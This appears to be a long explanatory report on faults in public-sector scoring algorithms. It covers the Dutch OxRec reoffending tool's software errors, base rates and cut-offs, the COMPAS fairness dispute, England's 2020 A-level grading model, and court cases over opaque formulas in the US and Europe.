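The software underestimated the risk of general reoffending in 75% of combinations, by 4.9 points on average, and overestimated it in the rest, by 6.2 points on average. The largest errors exceeded 15 points. Errors for violent reoffending averaged a point or less, because the two violence formulas differ less from each other.

The 21% is a share of combinations, each counted once, not a share of people. A combination for a prisoner held for one to two years counts as much as one for a prisoner held for less than six months, although the Dutch trial had 12 times as many prisoners in the second group.

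This could reverse the main finding. The swap would raise the scores of non-prisoners, who made up 41% of the people in the trial, and lower the scores of prisoners held for at least six months, who made up only 13%. It would not change the scores of the 45% held for less than six months. The other faults lowered many scores too, but usually by only a point or two. If the services' clients are still roughly like the people in the trial, the large errors in general reoffending scores were more often overestimates than underestimates.

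The benchmark is also debatable. The Inspectorate's correct version includes migration background, which the services could not lawfully use, so part of the measured error comes from their having to handle that variable in some other way. They set it to 30.75% for everyone, which made every score deviate from the full model because no individual has that value. For someone who had served a short sentence and didn't misuse drugs, this was the only error in the general score.

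However, the simulation leaves out the faults that are hardest to measure. Both versions use Swedish weights and assume that officers answer the questions as the developers meant them. The 21% therefore measures how far the software departs from the intended model. Nobody has published a comparison of the software's scores with what people actually did.

The Inspectorate's press release left out most of these distinctions. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) reports that risk was wrongly assessed in about a quarter "of the recommendations" and that the tool mostly underestimated it. A member of parliament then asked the government about errors in a quarter of cases.

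Fazel thinks the Inspectorate exaggerated the effect. His team simulated 100,000 people and found an average difference in risk of about 1%. This is close to the Inspectorate's own averages for violent reoffending but far below those for general reoffending. An average can also hide large errors if positive and negative ones cancel out. Fazel added that the errors arose in the local software, without the developers' involvement.

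### Checks that would have found the faults

None of the faults required advanced methods to find. The developers had published the formulas, but that didn't help because nobody systematically compared them with the code. According to the Inspectorate, the services had too few software tests, never repeated the validation and had no person or committee responsible for the tools. These checks would have been enough:

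| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
| Swapped formulas | Calculate the risk of a prisoner and a non-prisoner by hand and compare it with the software's result |
| Short-term prisoners treated as non-prisoners | Repeat this for every possible length of detention |
| Wrong drug weight | Change one answer at a time and check that the total moves by the published weight |
| Severe mental illness missing | Compare predicted and actual reoffending among people with a diagnosis |
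| Changed definitions | Have officers answer the questions for the same files under both definitions |
| Swedish weights | Refit the model on recent Dutch cases and compare both versions on later ones |

The first three checks take a few dozen calculations, which a program can repeat after every update. The checks need to cover every answer. A tester who tried only a typical prisoner, held for a few months, would have seen the right formula applied, because two faults cancelled out.

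Following up real cases would also have exposed the swap. Based on the trial's averages, the software would have predicted about 350 reoffenders among 1,000 non-prisoners, compared with 280 in reality. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the services would have had to compare predicted and actual rates separately for prisoners and non-prisoners. Checking the AUC within each group would have revealed almost nothing, because both formulas rank people by nearly the same total. For the same reason, the faulty scores were still somewhat useful for comparing similar people. But the reports showed judges the percentages and bands, which were unreliable.

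### The pause and the unanswered question about sentences

The Inspectorate told the services' boards about its first findings in July 2025. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the justice ministry's reply to the report, states that the services corrected the swap that autumn. A footnote describes the fault that had kept the swap from affecting short-term prisoners, but the letter does not state whether the services have also fixed that fault. The ministry promises a full check of the software before the tool is used again.

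The services paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have used it about 25,000 more times since July. Van Bruggen (2026), the state secretary responsible, defended the delay in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, saying the services needed time to prepare new working arrangements. During the pause, officers still assess the risk of reoffending with a structured questionnaire, and colleagues may check each other's advice.

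The services maintain that OxRec only ever served as a "mirror" for the officer's own judgement, though their training podcast compared that judgement without the tool to a coin toss. They want to bring it back because they believe it makes advice more consistent. Their entry in the public Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, was last changed on 16 February 2026. According to the entry, the tool is "in development" and the services are repeating the Dutch validation. Van Bruggen promised Parliament a progress report in autumn 2026.

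Nobody knows whether the faults changed anyone's sentence. The Inspectorate found 97 published judgments that mention OxRec but did not study its influence on advice or sentencing. The state secretary said there were no known cases of people punished more heavily without justification because of such scores (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)*), but this is weak reassurance because nobody has looked for such cases.

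Wherever the services kept the 13 answers, they could recalculate the scores and find out how many real people got the wrong band, and whether it was too high or too low. The government argues that it cannot reconstruct afterwards what an officer would have advised with a correct score. This is true of an individual officer, but the services could compare the advice given to people with the same correct risk whom the software put in different bands. That would give at least a rough idea of how much the errors mattered.

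Which features to keep is also unresolved. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec had wide margins of error and might lead to unequal treatment by race or social class, according to Maastricht University's *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec*. He singled out the neighbourhood score, which can indicate a person's ethnicity. The services replied that the score changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average.

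That reply weakens their case, because the standards of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights allow an agency to use a likely proxy for race or nationality only if, among other conditions, it substantially improves the predictions. A feature with almost no effect can hardly meet that condition. The Inspectorate raised the same objection to income, whose effect nobody has measured.

Van Bruggen has said that the services will remove a feature only if the distinction it makes is unjustified, and she accepts that ignoring such factors can make the estimates less realistic. If the services remove neighbourhood or income, they will have to refit the model to avoid repeating the earlier mistake.

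### PATTERN and Preselect Recidive

US federal prisons use a points score called PATTERN to help decide which prisoners can use earned credits to leave prison earlier. In 2021, the Justice Department acknowledged that errors had put some prisoners in the wrong risk category, and it introduced a corrected version. A wrong category in PATTERN can directly affect whether a prisoner may use those credits, whereas a wrong band in OxRec affects someone's freedom only through an officer's advice and a judge's decision.

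Preselect Recidive, a Dutch tool, uses police records to help decide whether a young suspect needs a fuller risk assessment. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025), a review found that the tool predicted reoffending somewhat less well than when the University of Amsterdam developed it in 2013. The letter mentions no calculation errors. The ministry aims to review such tools about every five years, but this review began in 2019 and took until 2023 because of problems obtaining the data.

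Still, the review did what nobody did for OxRec, and it led to plans for a new statistical model by the end of 2025. In the meantime, the ministry kept using the old version on the advice of an independent committee, which thought it still predicted better than professionals alone. The ministry also asked the researchers to re-examine features that might discriminate, including how often the police had registered members of a young person's household as suspects.

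## Cut-offs, rare events and grades fixed by formula

Once the Dutch probation services have repaired OxRec's software, officers will see the percentages its developers intended, but somebody will still have to decide what should happen to a person who scores 35%. That decision can be wrong for most of the people it affects even if every score is accurate, particularly when the behaviour an agency is looking for is rare.

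### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a benefits agency checks 100,000 claimants, of whom 2% are breaking the rules. The check catches 80% of those people and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rules | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| Total | 11,400 | 88,600 | 100,000 |

Only 1,600 of the 11,400 flags, or 14%, are right. This share, called the check's *precision*, is low because there are 49 honest claimants for every dishonest one, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrong flags. The agency could truthfully say that the check classifies 90% of claimants correctly, but a check that flagged nobody would be right about 98%.

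If *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of breaches caught and *f* the share of honest people flagged, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

With a base rate of 20%, the same check would produce 16,000 correct flags and 8,000 wrong ones, a precision of 67%. An agency that tests its check on files its staff already found suspicious will therefore measure a much higher precision than it can expect among claimants in general.

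The flags are still useful for choosing which files to read, because a flagged claimant is seven times as likely as a random one to be breaking the rules. If the agency ran a second check on the 11,400 flagged people, with the same error rates but separate evidence such as payslips, 1,280 correct flags and 980 wrong ones would remain. Precision would rise to 57%, but the two checks together would miss 720 of the 2,000 breaches.

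### Working out a cut-off from the costs of errors

Imagine that the agency is considering whether to suspend someone's payments, and that the probability of a breach is *p*. If it suspends them, there is a chance of 1 − *p* that it harms an honest person, at a cost of *C*<sub>FP</sub> (for false positive). If it does nothing, there is a chance of *p* that it misses a breach, at a cost of *C*<sub>FN</sub> (for false negative). Suspension has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub> is less than *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>, which is true when *p* is above

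$$t = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If a wrongful suspension is four times as bad as a missed case, the cut-off is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. No household in the invented town scores above 45%, so the office should not suspend anyone on the score alone. But if a needless phone call is a quarter as bad as a missed case, the cut-off for a call is 20%, and the office should phone 2,000 households. The formula works only if the scores are well calibrated, and it leaves out any harm from correct decisions.

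Every cut-off also implies a view of how bad the two errors are relative to each other. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly labelling someone high-risk. A ratio of 2.6 gives a cut-off of 28%, and a ratio of 15 gives about 6%. Among people right at the 6% cut-off, a court that used it would jail about 15 who would not reoffend for each one who would.

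Whether that is acceptable is a political question, but people often settle it without discussing it. OxRec's cut-offs come from its developer's instructions. Caf has no fixed cut-off, so the number of inspectors largely determines how far down the list they get. If such an agency doubled its inspectors, it would start checking people with lower scores, even though nobody had decided that needless checks mattered less.

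### What "high risk" means

The Dutch probation services use the word "high" for very different probabilities. Assuming the label alone decided what happened, the last column of the table shows how much worse missing a case would have to be than wrongly applying the label to justify each cut-off.

| Tool and predicted offence | "High" starts at | Implied cost of a missed case |
|---|---|---|
| Static-99R, sexual offence | 19.6% | 4.1 times a wrong label |
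| OxRec, violent offence | 30% | 2.3 times |
| OxRec, any offence | 50% | Equal |

A lower cut-off for more serious crimes is sensible, but it can mislead anyone who sees only the risk label. A 25% risk is "high" on Static-99R, "medium" on OxRec's violence scale and "low" on its general scale. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, officers who use Static-99R see the points and the band but no percentage. They may not realise that about four in five people at the bottom of the "high" band are not expected to commit another sexual offence. Nobody has checked whether the percentages are right for Dutch offenders.

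Reports based on OxRec give the percentage, but most of the published judgments that mention the tool give only the band.

The same label from one tool can also mean different levels of risk for men and women. COMPAS, the American risk score that Coston tested, rates defendants from 1 to 10 and calls scores of 8 or more "high". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 61% of men with that label reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women. The developer sells a separate version for women, but the Florida county in the study did not use it.

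### Two sets of figures about COMPAS

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its developer, formerly called Northpointe, derives the scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. The scores do not use race as an input.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, where judges use them mainly to decide on pretrial release. Its reporters checked who was arrested again within two years and counted every score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

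| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, 45% (805 of 1,795) had a higher-risk score, nearly twice the share among White defendants. Among defendants who did reoffend, White defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups, as the last row shows, and that the differences in error rates were "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules".

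Both sets of figures come from the same eight counts, and Chouldechova shows how they are connected. Start with the people who reoffend, and multiply by the share of them with higher-risk scores, 1 − FNR (the false negative rate). This gives the correct flags. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the number of people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

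$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

For Black defendants this is 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720, or 45%. For White defendants it is 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523, or 23%.

Because the base rates differ, a tool with a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups would have a false positive rate of 46% for Black defendants and 28% for White defendants. When base rates differ, a tool that wrongly flags some people cannot have precision, false positive rates and false negative rates that are all equal across the groups. Chouldechova cites two other research teams that reached closely related results at about the same time.

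Judges and defendants are likely to care about different rows of the table. A judge who sees a higher-risk score wants to know how many people with that score reoffend, while a defendant who does not intend to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting that score anyway. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased for the judge but biased from the defendant's point of view.

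The two rates are easy to confuse. Among defendants who had no new arrest, 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the White ones had higher-risk scores. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 37% of the Black defendants and 41% of the White ones had no new arrest. ProPublica itself confused the two in its answer to Northpointe, where it wrote that 45% of "higher risk" Black defendants were misclassified, compared with 23% of White ones.

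### What later work concluded

Choosing a different cut-off does not remove the gap. Chouldechova found a significant gap even at a much higher cut-off than ProPublica's, which critics had called too low. A court could reduce the gap by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but it would then treat people with the same score differently because of their race.

*The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) describes another difference that had received less attention. The tool rated 59% of Black defendants as higher risk, more than the 51% who reoffended, and 35% of White defendants, fewer than the 39% who reoffended. This difference also follows from the groups' different reoffending rates if scores are to be equally reliable in both groups.

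*Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues against using unequal false positive rates as a measure of unfairness. One reason for caution is that the rate depends on who else is in the group. Suppose 450 of 1,000 people who do not reoffend have high scores. If the police start arresting another 1,000 people for trivial offences, all with low scores and no later arrests, the false positive rate falls from 45% to 22.5%, even though the court has not treated any of the original 1,000 differently.

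*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica's reporters built their dataset had inflated the two-year reoffending rate to 45.1%, when it should have been 36.2%. The correction hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands, but it does lower the precision. With the overall error rates unchanged, the formula gives a precision of about 52%, down from 61%, so nearly half of all higher-risk labels were wrong.

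Northpointe was wrong to dismiss the error rates as having no practical use, because they determine who is harmed by the tool's mistakes, although the dispute does not show that the tool is racially biased. Chouldechova calculates that under a simple policy that adds 12 months to the sentence of everyone with a high score, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve 2.6 months more on average than White defendants who would not have. If a high score leads to drug treatment or help finding work instead, the same false positives do much less harm. The base rates also count arrests, which are a flawed proxy for crime.

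### How a school's past results set its pupils' grades

A system can also fix in advance how many people get each result. In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams, including A levels, because of the pandemic. Pupils usually take A levels at 18, and universities base many of their offers on the results. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, asked teachers for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and for a ranking of the pupils in each subject. A statistical model then replaced most of the teachers' grades.

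Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the model. The model started with the distribution of grades a school's pupils had achieved in the subject in recent years. It then moved this distribution up or down if the current pupils had done better or worse than their predecessors in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. Finally, it assigned the predicted grades to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them.

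Ofqual's example is a school where 89 pupils took a subject over three years. The last column applies that record to a class of 30, assuming the class's GCSE results are typical for the school, and rounds to whole pupils.

| Grade | Past pupils | Share with this grade or better | Places in this year's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6 | 6.7% | 1–2 |
| A | 11 | 19.1% | 3–6 |
| B | 21 | 42.7% | 7–13 |
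| C | 28 | 74.2% | 14–22 |
| D | 13 | 88.8% | 23–27 |
| E | 6 | 95.5% | 28–29 |
| Ungraded | 4 | 100% | 30 |

The third-best pupil gets an A, however good they are. The pupil in last place fails because four others failed in earlier years, even if the teacher expected a C. A pupil's own GCSE results don't help much, because the model uses them only as part of the group's average.

Past results are a poor guide for very small classes, so Ofqual made an exception for them. It measured the size of a class by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the past entry:

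$$H = \frac{1}{0.5/n_{\text{now}} + 0.5/n_{\text{past}}}$$

If *H* was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, only the model counted. In between, the predicted distribution combined the two, with a weight of (15 − *H*)/10 on the teachers' grades. For a class of six with 30 past pupils, *H* is 10, so the teachers' grades and the model had equal weight.

The exception was statistically reasonable, but it favoured pupils in small classes because teachers' grades were generous. In German, where 70% of schools and colleges had small groups, the share of grades at A or above rose by 13.3 percentage points from the year before. In psychology, where only 8% had them, it rose by 0.5 points.

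### The right total and the wrong pupils

The model lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades, about 281,000, and raised just over 2%. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but a student who needed an A for a university place could lose it by getting a B.

Ofqual faced a real problem, because the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year. Most of the teachers it interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day, but even perfectly realistic predictions could have caused some inflation.

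Suppose ten pupils each have a 60% chance of a B and a 40% chance of a C. An honest teacher predicts ten Bs, because a B is each pupil's most likely grade, but an exam would have produced about six Bs and four Cs. A formula can match those totals by giving Cs to the four pupils ranked lowest. However, if the ranking of such similar pupils is no better than chance, the formula gives the right grade to only 5.2 of them on average, compared with 6 for the teacher. It can grade more pupils correctly than the teacher only if the ranking is a good enough guide to which pupils would have got Cs.

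Ofqual tested the model on data from 2019, when pupils had sat exams, and found that in 51 of 55 A-level subjects more than 90% of predicted grades were within one grade of the actual result. But Ofqual assumed in these tests that the ranking of pupils was correct, so the tests could not show whether it was.

Ofqual also compared groups when it checked for discrimination. It found no evidence that the model had introduced bias, and its *Annex Q* (2020) reports similar levels of adjustment for richer and poorer pupils. Neither finding rules out serious errors for individuals. Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* later estimated that a white girl at a typical school had a 15.7% chance of a three-grade gap between her teachers' grades and the calculated ones. That gap is presumably the total across all her subjects, since the model lowered only 0.2% of single grades by that much.

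On 17 August 2020, four days after pupils received their A-level results, Ofqual replaced the calculated grade with the teacher's grade wherever the teacher's was higher (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

Jon Coles, who ran a group of 87 schools, told Britain's Covid inquiry that officials had started by asking how to avoid grade inflation, when they should have asked what was fairest to young people (Schools Week, *'It's too late to do anything'*). The government had directed Ofqual to keep overall results similar to those of earlier years, as far as possible. Another witness, quoted by Tes, replied that keeping standards steady is itself "a form of caring about fairness", because pupils from different years compete with one another. She doubted that the public would have accepted any form of standardisation.

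Her point about fairness between years is good, but it does not justify basing a pupil's grade on what other pupils achieved in 2017. The public also had little chance to object beforehand. Ofqual had consulted on its plans, but Meadows, its deputy chief regulator at the time, says in Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests* that people did not understand the true impact of what they were asked about. A class list like the one above would have shown them that somebody had to come last and fail.

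## Hidden reasoning and the right to challenge a decision

English pupils knew in August 2020 that a formula had set their grades, and Ofqual had published the formula. People affected by other systems often know much less. A defendant in Wisconsin could see his risk score but not how a company had calculated it. Disabled people in Idaho learned that the state had cut their care budgets but not why. A mistake in such a system can last for years, because the people with the strongest reason to look for it can't see how the system reached its decision.

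### Where opacity comes from

The sociologist Jenna Burrell described three sources of opacity in her 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*. A company or agency may keep its method secret. The people affected may lack the training to understand code or statistics, even if they are allowed to see them. Or a model may combine so many features in such complicated ways that specialists can't follow it either. A more basic problem is that people may not know an agency used an algorithm on them at all.

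Secrecy, technical complexity and lack of notice each need a different remedy. A court can order an agency to publish its formula, but a family that has just lost part of its care budget can't do much with a list of weights unless it pays an expert to interpret them. Neither publication nor expert help is of use to someone who never learns that a computer selected their file.

A system can be opaque for several reasons at once. Idaho first refused to reveal its budget formula, calling it a trade secret. In *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*, Stanley (2017) interviewed the claimants' lawyer, Richard Eppink, who had questioned the responsible officials under oath. Each official said that somebody else knew how the formula worked, until they were "pointing around in a circle", even though the formula only added and subtracted dollar amounts in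 a spreadsheet.

An algorithm's complexity is partly a choice. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that the organisation decides which type of model to use, and that a simpler one often performs nearly as well. Even if nobody can follow a complex model's calculations, the agency can disclose what the model is meant to predict, its training data and its error rates.

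Hidden reasoning also makes discrimination hard to detect. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that people who don't know why a system reached a decision can hardly tell whether their ethnic origin played a part. Even a full explanation of one decision might not reveal this. Amsterdam found the bias in its welfare model by comparing error rates between groups, which no single applicant could have done.

### What a person needs to challenge a result

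To challenge a computed result effectively, a person needs:

1. notice that an agency used a tool, and what it decided as a result;
2. the inputs, meaning the information about them that went into the calculation;
3. the rule that turned those inputs into a result;
4. some way to show that the result is wrong;
5. someone with the power to change it.

In the invented town, a family with irregular earnings, a large benefit and no grown child at home scores 33.2%, above the cut-off of 30%. Suppose its earnings were in fact steady and a clerk entered them wrongly. If the family sees the inputs, it can point out the mistake, but it needs the rule to see that the correction lowers its score to 15.4%. If the inputs are right and the office has mistyped a weight, the family can't detect the error without the rule. Neither the inputs nor the rule will help if the person who hears the complaint can't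 change the result.

American courts have long required something similar under the constitutional guarantee of *due process*, which forbids the state from taking away liberty or property without a fair procedure. A Texas teacher facing dismissal, for instance, must be told the reason in enough detail to be able to show any error in it, and must get a timely hearing before an impartial body with some expertise. These requirements are hard to apply to a number from a private company's software.

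### Checking the answers but not the calculation

The best-known American ruling on the question is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report in which COMPAS rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk scores. The two sentences totaled 11 years, six of them in confinement.

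The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. COMPAS's developer has also said he didn't design it for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, would not reveal how it weighted the answers or calculated the scores. Loomis could see the scores and a list of 21 questions with his answers, such as the number of times he had been arrested (12). The court considered this enough, because he could check the answers and argue that other information contradicted the scores. All seven justices agreed that judges may consider COMPAS, but not as the deciding factor in whether someone can safely be supervised in the community. Every report with a COMPAS score must now carry four warnings:

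- The company keeps the weights and the calculation secret.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

Loomis's sentence stood, and in 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear his case.

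The court was right that checking the answers is useful, but correct answers don't guarantee a correct score. The man outside prison in the OxRec example would have found nothing wrong with his 13 answers, yet the software put his risk ten percentage points too high because it used the formula for prisoners. The warnings don't solve this problem either, because a judge who reads that the weights are secret still can't tell whether the score is too high or too low, or by how much.

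The sentencing judge said later that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the court relied on the fact that other evidence supported them. That makes Loomis's own sentence easier to defend, but it is an odd basis for a general rule, because courts lose little by leaving out a score that changes nothing, and a defendant needs to be able to test one that affects the sentence.

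A federal court in Texas was stricter a year later. From 2011 the Houston school district rated teachers partly by a *value-added* score, an estimate of how much a teacher contributed to pupils' progress in standardised tests. A private company, SAS, calculated the score by comparing the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average and dividing the difference by its margin of error. A score below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five bands. The scores made up half of a teacher's appraisal at first and 30% later.

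The Houston school district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it considered ineffective, and it judged head teachers partly on whether they met that goal. Yet it never checked the scores and had no access to SAS's code. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas noted in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) that the district admitted teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, although he had seen far more of the code than any teacher could.

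The district also told teachers that it would not recalculate a single score after finding a mistake, because that would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. Suppose, for example, that the pupils of four teachers improve by 2, 4, 6 and 8 points, an average of 5. If the last figure is corrected to 12, the average rises to 6, and the third teacher drops from above average to exactly average even though her own data hasn't changed. A teacher would therefore need everyone else's data as well as her own to check her score.

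The court compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeal court had overturned the dismissals because the samples had been destroyed and the controllers could not have them retested. A general description of the laboratory's methods had not been enough. The Houston court applied the same reasoning to the scores but did not order SAS to reveal its code. If a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, it wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy, "while leaving the trade secrets intact".

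The ruling allowed the case to go to trial, but the district settled before it did, in October 2017, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*. The district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores, set up a panel with teachers to discuss appraisals, and pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to the teachers' union AFT.

The two courts ruled on different facts, so they disagreed less than it may seem. The Wisconsin court treated the COMPAS score as one factor among several, and Loomis had the answers the score was based on. In Houston, district policy made teachers' scores very hard to ignore, and the teachers lacked both the formula and much of the data.

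The Texas judge dismissed the claim that the scores measured teaching too poorly to be rational, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". Under this ruling, a teacher has a right to find out whether the district calculated her score correctly, but no right to a score that measures good teaching. Such due process would have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas, but it would not have prevented the use of medical cost as a proxy for illness, because that software made its calculations exactly as intended.

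### Faults that came out only through lawsuits

Idaho's Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for adults with developmental disabilities to live at home instead of in an institution. Each year an assessor records what help a person needs, and a formula turns the answers into a budget. For one woman, the formula started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, giving $30,167.94 before further adjustments for other needs.

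In 2011 people began contacting Eppink because their budgets had dropped by 20 or 30%. He sued, and within weeks the judge ordered the state to disclose the formula. His side then spent about $50,000 on experts to examine it.

*K.W. v. Armstrong* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) reports that the state's software could use only 733 of the 3,512 records of past participants that the state started with. The state discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and hundreds more because their identity numbers matched nobody in its systems. One record gave a person's budget as $24 million. (The judgment gives the loss as 66% of the original sample, but by these figures it was 79%.) The state argued that 733 records were still enough for a statistically sound result, but the judge replied that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too. One region was in fact under-represented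 because of a change in its record-keeping.

These were faults in the data and in the upkeep of the tool. The state knew that it should recalibrate the formula every year but hadn't done so, and it had never checked how many people got too little. Its staff estimated that the budget could be inadequate for 10 to 15% of participants, or several hundred people. When staff still reviewed budgets on request, they raised 62% of those they reviewed. People with bad results were presumably more likely to ask, so this figure can't be applied to all budgets. But it was a clear warning, and the state then abolished the reviews.

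The appeals that remained were weak. A programme manager could raise a budget only if a person's "health and safety" required it. A hearing officer could send a care plan back for reconsideration but could not change the budget. The letters didn't help much either, since the judge had found in 2014 that they gave only a "general explanation that several factors may have affected" a budget, without showing which ones had (quoted in The Spokesman-Review, *On Medicaid cuts*, 2014).

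The judge struck down the formula in March 2016. That June, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K W et al v. Armstrong et al* (2016), he allowed inspection of the budget data but did not decide whether people could also see the questionnaire behind their assessments. The ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2016) addressed this by requiring the state to plan for people to see every part of the assessment they needed for a challenge. The state also had to plan for them to have a suitable person to help them and to know what "health and safety" meant.

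Despite the court win, Idaho still had no fair new system as of November 2025, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. When the state considered a new assessment tool, the tool's publisher refused to let Medicaid recipients read the manual. A judge ruled in 2023 that keeping the manual from people throughout their appeals "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert, to speed things up. In the meantime, the court's injunction had restored the old budgets, so the case helped the people affected long before it was resolved.

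Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. The state then introduced an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Its code contained errors. Many people lost a large part of their care, and the nurses could tell them only that the computer had decided.

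Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of some of the people affected. The lawsuit revealed that the software company had used a version of the algorithm that ignored problems related to diabetes. A separate mistake in the coding of cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours of care, usually too few. A person with cerebral palsy could not have found this mistake even by reading the assessment form closely, because the answers on it were correct.

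A state court struck the system down in 2018 because the state had not properly notified the public before changing its rules, not because of the coding errors. Courts may well find it easier to rule on a missed procedural step than on a disputed calculation, so a lawsuit can end a faulty system without establishing how many people it harmed.

### Rights to an explanation in Europe

European claimants have relied mostly on privacy and data-protection law. In February 2020, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a system that combined records from many Dutch agencies to flag people for fraud investigations. The government would not publish the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. It also didn't automatically tell people when the system had flagged them. The court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because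 nobody outside the government could verify whether such a serious intrusion was justified. It reached this conclusion without needing to find that SyRI had wrongly flagged any particular person. The government did not appeal.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people and gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years companies could avoid these rules by splitting the work, with one company calculating a score and another making the decision. The EU Court of Justice closed most of this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated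 decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The same reasoning could apply to a government score that an official nearly always follows. But how closely officials follow a score is a question of fact, and the agency usually has the evidence.

In February 2025 the court explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach the result. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a data-protection authority or court, which then decides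 how much the person may see.

A personal explanation of this kind helps someone find a mistake in their own data. It is less useful for finding one that affects everyone, because the explanation comes from the organisation that made the mistake. Spain's Supreme Court dealt with that problem in September 2025, when it ordered the government to give Civio, a group that campaigns for open government, access to the source code of BOSCO, the program that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio had found that BOSCO was refusing people who met the legal conditions, including some widowed pensioners and large families. It had asked for the code in 2018, but the government refused, and lower courts accepted the government's arguments about intellectual property and security.

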